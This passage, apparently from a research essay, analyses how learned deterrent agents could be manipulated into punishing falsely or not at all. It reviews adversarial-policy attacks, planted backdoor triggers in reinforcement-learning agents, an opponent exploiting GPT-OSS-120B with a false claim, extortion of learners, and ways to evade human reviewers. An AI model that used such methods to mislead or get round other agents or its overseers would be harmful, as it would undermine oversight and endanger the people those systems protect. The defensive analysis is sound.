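In the main game experiments, attackers faced a frozen victim, could run as many trials as their resources allowed without penalty, and often had a copy of the victim to practise on. The victims took in detailed observations, and the games were zero-sum. All, some or none of these conditions may apply to a learned deterrent.

Deterrence gives a defender a reason to freeze its policy. Schelling notes in *The Art of Commitment* that nations have bluffed, and have also made sincere threats and then changed their minds, so threats are hard to make persuasive. A fixed policy rules out such a change of mind during a crisis. But it also lets an attacker treat the agent as part of the environment, and once one challenger has visibly escaped punishment, others can copy its signal. Governments can respond to such a setback. Jervis says the United States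 was anxious to use force to free a captured ship, the *Mayaguez*, to show that it would still defend its interests after leaving Indochina. A frozen agent will repeat its mistake until its operators step in.

The comparison is weakest on free trials. The cyclic adversary could lose hundreds of thousands of practice games with no penalty beyond the computation used, but a challenger whose disabling signal fails will probably be punished. If each signal it tries has a 1% chance of working, it can expect 99 failures before the first success. It loses 26 per failure, or 2,574 in total, and then needs about 429 successful crossings, at a gain of 6 each, to recover the loss. It also can't easily tell whether a signal worked, because the defender lets one crossing in ten go unpunished anyway.

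A challenger looking for a signal that disables the deterrent could reduce the risk by crossing the line only slightly at first. Snyder mentions such "salami tactics" as an objection to Schelling's view that defenders have a tactical advantage. But a signal that prevents retaliation for a minor crossing may not prevent it for a major one. Searching for a signal that triggers the deterrent is less risky for the sender, because most failed attempts have no consequences and a successful one harms somebody else. If signals have to be tested on the real agent, triggering is therefore the more likely threat, though a long run of strange traffic might lead the operators to investigate.

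An attacker who can run a copy of the agent avoids most of this difficulty, because they can test any number of signals in private and reach the 81% confidence that a disabling attack requires. Even a similar system may help, as people practised the Go attack on one program and then used it on others. People facing human opponents rarely have anything comparable to practise on. In 1907–08, for example, Roosevelt had no such way to test his message before he presented his dispute with Japan as very tense. He expected Britain to help by restraining Japan. According to Jervis, the British instead decided that Washington was the side that needed a warning, and became less willing to cooperate.

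Keeping the agent secret as a precaution conflicts with the purpose of a deterrent, because the defender has to convince challengers that p is high. The defender also has to hide how p varies with what challengers do. Demonstrating the agent under ordinary conditions can do both. Selling the same agent to many customers would make it easy for an attacker to obtain a copy.

Detailed observations give an attacker more to manipulate, and Gleave and colleagues had more success in environments with more dimensions. A deterrent might need only a few inputs. An agent with 20 yes-or-no inputs has about a million possible observations, so its developers can check its response to each one. With 200 inputs, there are about 10^60, which is too many to check. A short list of inputs therefore offers more protection against unexplained blind spots than any defense tested in Go.

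The protection is incomplete for two reasons. First, an input such as "the supplier's machines attacked" may itself come from a network that reads detailed data, and an attacker can then target that network. Second, simple rules can be easy to trigger falsely, so the inputs have to be hard to fake as well as few. For example, if the rule is to cut off any supplier after three failed log-ins from its address, a competitor who can fake the address can trigger it without machine learning.

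Deterrence is not zero-sum, but this last difference matters less to the attacker than one might expect. Since g and c are fixed, a challenger that maximises g − p · c is searching for the signal that makes p as small as possible, much as an adversary in Go finds weaknesses by trying to win. But the search may also find signals that lower p without exploiting a misjudgement, such as a threat to retaliate, which could give the defender a good reason not to punish.

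*SUB-PLAY* (2024), which studies attacks on teams of agents that see only part of their surroundings, argues that deployed agents are bound to be exploitable because finding an equilibrium is computationally hard. This argument fits deterrence better than Go in one respect, because Go is zero-sum and deterrence usually isn't. Standard methods find an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games quickly relative to the size of the payoff table, although Go's table is impossibly large. No comparably fast method is known for games in general. But worst-case hardness doesn't make every game hard, and a deterrent with a few inputs and a simple rule may be easy to analyse completely.

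### Leaving the decision to a person

Perhaps the best protection against odd signals triggering the deterrent is to let the agent raise an alarm and leave the punishment to a human. Schelling argues that decisions, not accidents, cause wars, so the remedy is to constrain decisions as well as prevent accidents.

In the model, a reviewer could make a large difference. If an attacker has pushed q up to 0.7, and a reviewer rejects 95% of false alarms and 10% of real ones, q falls to 0.035 and p only to 0.81. The gap between them grows from 0.2, which is too small to deter, to 0.775, about three times what deterrence requires. The reviewer could also ask the accused party for an explanation. Schelling proposed something similar for the superpowers, so that each could tell the other that an explosion had been an accident and that it was not responding as if attacked.

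Checking whether an alarm is real takes time. Schelling's main worry was that a country whose weapons might not survive a first strike would have only minutes to decide. It could act at once and perhaps start a war by mistake, or wait and perhaps lose the ability to retaliate. He therefore favoured forces that could survive an attack, such as missiles on submarines, over forces that depended on quick warning. He made the same point about bombers kept in the air, which may have more accidents than bombers on the ground but reduce the pressure to act on an ambiguous warning. The equivalent for the guard program is a punishment that works just as well after a delay. The company can cut off its supplier after a day's investigation, provided an attacker cannot destroy the evidence in the meantime.

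A reviewer can also be wrong in the same direction as the agent. Snyder summarises Jervis's finding that decision-makers tend to see what they expect to see, and to overestimate how much of the harm their opponents cause is intentional. Jervis (1988) adds that in the final stages of a deep conflict, leaders may wrongly see war as inevitable and a first strike as the only way to limit the destruction. A false alarm would then fit what they already believe. The 95% rejection rate may therefore hold in quiet periods but not in a crisis, when a third party has the most to gain from interfering.

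A reviewer who sees only the agent's alarms cannot catch a disabling signal, because a successful signal prevents the alarm. The defender needs another way to discover the crossing, such as random inspections or the damage itself. The defender can still punish a crossing discovered late, whereas a Go program cannot take back a lost game. If the signal has cut p to 0.1, and more than a sixth of the missed crossings are later discovered and fully punished, the total probability rises back above 0.25 (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/6). This may be easy when a crossing destroys something and the culprit is obvious. It is much harder when the attacker only copies data, or when the defender can see the damage but cannot tell who caused it.

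## Experiments and incidents closest to a manipulated deterrent

Nobody appears to have trained an agent to punish others and then searched for odd signals that make it punish an innocent party. In one study that bears directly on disabling a deterrent, an opponent trained against a frozen agent that punishes greed failed to exploit that agent. The rest of the evidence comes from programs that only seem to punish, games without punishment, and two real-world cases.

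### An attack on a trained punisher

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a small language model to play repeated games in which each player can cooperate or take advantage of the other. In one game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide coins each round. Each player has a private rock-paper-scissors hand. The player with the winning hand values every coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. The players send each other a message, then each proposes how many coins to take. Both do best in the long run if they tell the truth and leave the coins to whoever values them more. After each round, they see both hands and both proposals.

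Ordinary reinforcement learning made the models greedy. To produce agents that reciprocate, the team replaced the usual estimate of how well an action turned out, A¹, with

A¹(t) + βγ · A²(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) · A¹(k), summed over earlier steps k

A² is the same estimate for the opponent, γ is the discount factor and β sets the weight of the extra term. The sum measures how well things have gone for the agent lately. Training favours actions that help the opponent when the sum is positive and actions that hurt the opponent when it is negative.

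The punishment made greed unprofitable on average. These are the opponent's rewards per round:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Against an agent that always cooperates | 49.9 | 50.6 |
| Against the agent that punishes | 37.1 | 30.0 |

The team then froze the punishing agent and trained a new opponent to earn as much as possible against it. The opponent learned to cooperate. But the same kind of attack worked against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that the team ran with little reasoning. The opponent began to exploit it after about 50 training steps. For example, the opponent falsely claimed that scissors beat rock, which would have made it the player who valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and took fewer coins.

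That false claim was an absurd signal that worked, but nobody had trained GPT-OSS-120B to punish. The agent that did punish faced an easy test. Greed earned only 0.7 points more than cooperation against an agent that never punished, so even a mild punishment would deter greed. The agent also saw every proposal, so it hardly had to judge whether the opponent had been greedy. A deterrent that has to infer from indirect evidence that an opponent has crossed a line would be easier to mislead. As with the Go programs, a better attack might still succeed where this one failed.

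### Punishment that gives up, and punishment that never stops

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, had already built agents that start by cooperating, retaliate when exploited and then try to return to cooperation. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, made punishment a separate act that costs the punisher something. Their agent first trains a network to predict which of another player's actions would hurt it most, and treats those actions as defections. It then punishes a defection with probability

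p = 1 − (share of past periods in which punishment failed to reduce defection)

This keeps the agent from giving up reward to carry out punishments that don't work. In several games, it led to more cooperation in self-play than existing methods did.

An opponent that knew the rule could switch off the punishment without any odd signal by never giving in. Suppose it crosses the line once every period, gaining 10 each time and losing 40 when punished, as in the previous section's example. The rule counts the first two periods as successes by default, so p is 1 for three periods and then falls to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. On average, the opponent gains more than it loses from each crossing from the seventh period onward, and it has recovered its early losses by the 23rd. This calculation is an inference from the formula, since Tang and colleagues' opponents were learning agents rather than attackers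 who had studied the rule.

The comparison also produced the opposite failure, in agents trained with an older method that gives extra reward for punishments that match a group consensus. In a game where each agent should leave the other's coins alone, two agents trained this way punished every action, and neither learned to collect coins. Rewarding an agent for punishing, as the previous section suggested, can therefore undermine deterrence, which depends on treating guilty and innocent behaviour differently.

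*Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI* (2021) proposes an attack meant to cause false alarms. The attacker trains an agent that earns a reward of 1 whenever its victims fail to cooperate. This agent makes small changes intended to make each victim see the others as defectors. The attack is very close to triggering, but the paper presents it as an idealised attack with white-box access, and an outsider limited to ordinary actions would have a harder task.

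### Pricing programs that seem to punish

Economists have studied a possible learned punishment in much more detail. In a simulation that Calvano and colleagues published in 2020, two programs repeatedly set prices for competing products. Each program learns by trial and error and stores an estimated long-run value for every price it could charge, given the last price each program charged. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 combinations of last prices. The programs learn to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers force one program to undercut its rival, the rival cuts its own price, and then both return to their old prices. Calvano and colleagues interpreted the rival's price cut as punishment.

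Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of these programs, froze them and tested what triggers the response. A forced undercut made the rival lower its price in 1,013 pairs, but a forced price rise, which leaves the rival better off, had the same effect in 960. Epivent and Lambin had found this pattern earlier. In the terms of the previous section, p, the probability of punishing a crossing, is about 0.99, and q, the probability of punishing a harmless act, is about 0.94. Because p and q are so close, the loss from a punishment would have to be about 19 times the gain from a crossing to deter it.

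Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reject the explanation that the programs were acting like a strict cartel, which might punish any departure from the usual price, including a rise. Two frozen programs always move from a given pair of prices to the same next pair, so they eventually enter a repeating cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, all 225 possible price pairs lead to a single cycle, so prices would return to normal after any disturbance, whether or not the programs had learned to punish anything. The same table of 225 price pairs can hold a real punishment rule, since the researchers wrote two by hand and both worked.

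An agent could also evade the supposed punishment. A single undercut, the most obvious deviation and the only one the original test had checked, lost money overall in 946 pairs. The researchers then calculated the most profitable sequence of prices against each frozen partner, which raised profits by an average of 17.5%. Training five pairs until they met Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule reduced the gain to 10.4%.

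*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports stronger evidence of learned punishment. In every simulation that reached equilibrium play, a deviation brought retaliation, and the pattern varied less than in Calvano and colleagues' work. However, the analysis excludes simulations in which the tested deviation was profitable, and the deviation it tests is the price that would earn the most against the rival's last price, not the best long-run plan. One-off price cuts were rarely profitable in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's experiments either, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

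Pricing programs built on language models respond more selectively. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), they lowered prices on average after a rival's cut and raised them after a rival's increase. They also avoided cuts because they predicted a price war. A price rise would be a poor way to provoke these programs, though their average behaviour doesn't rule out rare sequences of prices that would provoke them.

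In *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023) had an attacker find such sequences in the market itself. The attacker started with no information about its competitor's frozen program. It tried different prices, recorded each reaction, and then calculated which repeating sequence would earn the most. Around 1,450 steps were enough to explore a program of the type Calvano and colleagues studied. The attacker then earned an average of 0.363 per step, while its victim earned 0.229.

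A failed trial cost the attacker only some profit for a short time, so it could try every option. A challenger practising on a real deterrent would risk more than that.

The victim recovered high profits when it retrained, but profits slowly fell over repeated rounds of attack and retraining. The attacker could avoid this cycle by choosing a gentler sequence that earned both firms 0.255. The victim's owner would then be better off than under the first attack and might see no reason to intervene. An attacker who manipulates a deterrent could similarly keep the deterrent's operators content, for instance by crossing the line only in ways that do them little harm.

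### Rivals and bystanders in games that are not zero-sum

The attack on the simulated robots assumed that whatever helps the adversary hurts the victim. Guo and colleagues dropped this assumption and trained the adversary to maximise the difference between the two sides' expected rewards:

V(adversary) − V(victim)

This matters most in a game like StarCraft II, where players also earn rewards during play, for example for collecting resources. An adversary can earn these rewards without harming the victim. The method won 98% of StarCraft II games, compared with 31% for the original attack, but it requires access to the victim's reward at each step.

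The new adversary must have won many games by ordinary strong play, so its higher win rate doesn't mean that it was better at misleading its victim. Guo and colleagues also tested a victim that could not see its opponent. This victim avoided defeat in 98% of games against the original attack's adversary but in only 24% against the new one. In the sumo game between four-legged robots, the new adversary avoided defeat in about 88% of games by using a loophole. It jumped to the ground before touching its opponent, which counted as a draw. A challenger might likewise find a harmful act that the deterrent's rules don't count as a crossing, without causing the deterrent to misjudge anything.

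*Imitating Opponent to Win* adds a network that learns to predict the victim's next action and passes the prediction to the adversary. In humanoid sumo, the adversary won 73% of games, compared with 36% using Guo and colleagues' method and 22% using the original method. When the researchers hid the victim from the adversary, leaving it only the predictions, the adversary still won 69%. With four-legged robots, it won 2% and mostly played for draws. The sumo result suggests that an attacker who has recorded enough of a learned deterrent's behaviour may not need a copy of its network.

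These players are still rivals in a contest, and none of them punishes anyone. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* is closer to the case of a competitor who wants a guard program to cut off somebody else's connection. Its adversaries are bystanders with no part in the victim's task. They learn from a reward for damaging or delaying the victim, and they estimate that reward from what they observe nearby.

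| Task | Victim's success rate without bystanders | With bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, one soldier against one | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft II, eight soldiers against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Simulated motorway | 100% | 12% |
| Simulated road junction | 72% | 28% |

A third party can thus ruin an agent's performance without attacking it or taking control of its sensors. But causing failure is easier than causing a particular response against a particular target. In the junction task, a single victim faced three hostile vehicles, which may have succeeded partly by blocking the road. The success rates don't distinguish blocking the road from misleading the victim's network. Retraining was also a poor defence. On one StarCraft II map, it raised the victim's win rate under attack from 0% to 80% but lowered its win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%.

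### Triggers that somebody planted

An opponent's moves can trigger a victim to fail if someone has trained the victim to respond to them that way. In *BackdooRL* (2021), Lun Wang and colleagues trained one policy to win and another to fail quickly, then trained a victim to imitate both. The victim normally plays to win, but it changes to the failing policy when its opponent performs a particular series of actions. Across four two-player games, the attack reduced the victim's win rate by 17% to 37%.

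The attack could look to an observer like the ones on KataGo, but Wang's team planted the weakness it exploited, while KataGo's adversary had to find one that nobody intended. The experiment shows that a network can be made to change its behaviour drastically in response to an opponent's harmless-looking actions, but not that ordinary training produces such responses.

A planted trigger could be the more serious threat to a deterrent when the attacker has access to the deterrent's training. The attacker already knows the signal, so it doesn't have to risk punishment to find it, and it can choose which response the signal causes. Testing the finished agent on ordinary crossings may not reveal the trigger. The developer also has to protect the training data and process, although that protection wouldn't help against a weakness like KataGo's.

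### Opponents that shape a learner

An agent that keeps learning is open to another kind of influence, in which its opponent changes what it learns. LOLA, a method that Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, makes an agent take account of its opponent's next learning step. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' weights, the first agent maximises

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η · ∇V₂)

where η · ∇V₂ is the change that the second agent is about to make in order to increase its own reward. An ordinary learner would treat θ₂ as fixed. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both lose if both defect, LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat. They cooperate as long as the other does and answer a defection with a defection.

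M-FOS, by Lu and colleagues (2022), treats the opponent's whole course of learning as a longer game, in which one move is a change of policy and the reward is the result of the next episode. Against a simple learner it discovered extortion, a strategy that Press and Dyson had described mathematically in 2012. The extorter arranges its responses so that

(its own average payoff − P) = χ · (the other's average payoff − P)

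where P is what each player gets when both defect, and χ is greater than 1. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and χ = 3, the victim does best by always cooperating. It then earns about 1.9 per round and the extorter 3.7, whereas mutual cooperation would give each of them 3. The victim accepts because every attempt to resist lowers its own reward.

An extorter could plausibly train a learning deterrent to tolerate violations in the same way, by continuing to commit them whatever the punishment. This can't work on a deterrent whose policy is frozen. The experiments involve small games, and the victims are adjusting to real losses, not misreading a strange signal. These experiments are evidence about how an attacker could change a punishment policy over time, but only weak evidence that one odd signal could trigger or prevent a punishment.

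Piche and colleagues cite a more recent method, ShapeLLM, in which language models steered other learning agents into exploitable outcomes. The punishing agent in their own experiment was frozen during the attack, so the experiment did not test whether it would have resisted the attack if it had still been learning.

### Language models in simulated crises

Language models make deterrence decisions in many simulated conflicts, usually without training for that role. In wargames among invented nations, Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Payne (2026) had leading models run opposing states through a multi-turn crisis. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), threats in Payne's simulation provoked escalation more often than they made the other side yield. Under pressure the models reduced violence, but they never made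 concessions or withdrew. These simulations test how models respond to threats they understand, so they don't cover misleading signals.

Experiments that reword a scenario without changing its facts come closer to a manipulated deterrent. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) did this and scored how much the resulting recommendations differed. Its examples from GPT-3.5 Turbo range from 0.15, for two similar answers, to 0.83. The models it tested are now old. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* describes work in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. The language a model reasons in should not affect its recommendation, because it has no bearing on whether an enemy has crossed a line.

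However, whoever runs the model chooses that language, and an opponent normally can't. The effect would be more worrying if a foreign government could produce it through the wording of a diplomatic message. Models can also change their decisions when researchers run the same prompt again, so an experiment has to show that a wording changes decisions by more than repetition does. The benchmark has much of the design this requires. It adds framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios, repeats each run and shuffles the order of the possible answers.

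Even a large effect of wording would only show that the model's decision is unstable. To exploit this, an attacker would need wording that pushes the decision in a chosen direction, even though they can't control the other details of the crisis. To measure that risk, researchers would have to train an adversary to write messages that make a model retaliate without cause or hold back after a real attack, then test those messages on new scenarios.

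### Spoofing automated traders

In financial markets, people already send signals to manipulate automated responses. Spoofers place large orders that they intend to cancel, so that other traders see demand or supply that isn't real. Michael Coscia, the first person convicted by a US jury under the 2010 anti-spoofing law, used a program to do this in 2011. The program placed a small order, which he wanted filled, on one side of the market and large orders on the other. When the price moved towards the small order, it cancelled the large ones, often within a fraction of a second. It then did the same in the opposite direction.

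Like an adversarial policy, spoofing uses actions available to any participant. A spoofer can also test its methods cheaply as long as nobody notices, because it can cancel an order before anyone fills it.

Spoofed orders work because they look like normal orders, unlike the bizarre play that beat KataGo. They exploit the sensible rule that heavy buying interest often comes before a price rise, so they would mislead a human trader too. The victims include people and hand-written programs as well as learned ones, and they respond by trading, whereas a deterrent responds by punishing. Court cases can establish that someone deliberately misled automated traders for profit, but not how often such attempts succeed, because they leave out spoofers who were never caught and those who failed and gave up.

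### The false missile alarm of 1983

The best-known false alarm in a real deterrent was accidental. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was genuine, and he reported a malfunction. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

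This was an ordinary error rather than a case of triggering, and the warning system was not a learned agent. But a rare, natural arrangement of sun, cloud and satellite produced a convincing signal of attack in a system built to detect one. The designers had presumably not tested that arrangement, just as large rings had rarely come up in KataGo's self-play.

Petrov doubted the alarm partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar also did not confirm the launches, and he knew that the system was new. Human reviewers are useful against strange signals because they can draw on such knowledge from outside the warning system. An attacker who expected such a review would try to produce a more believable alarm, perhaps one showing many missiles at a time of high tension. Clouds caused Petrov's alarm by accident, so the incident is a poor guide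 to how often a reviewer would stop a deliberate attempt.
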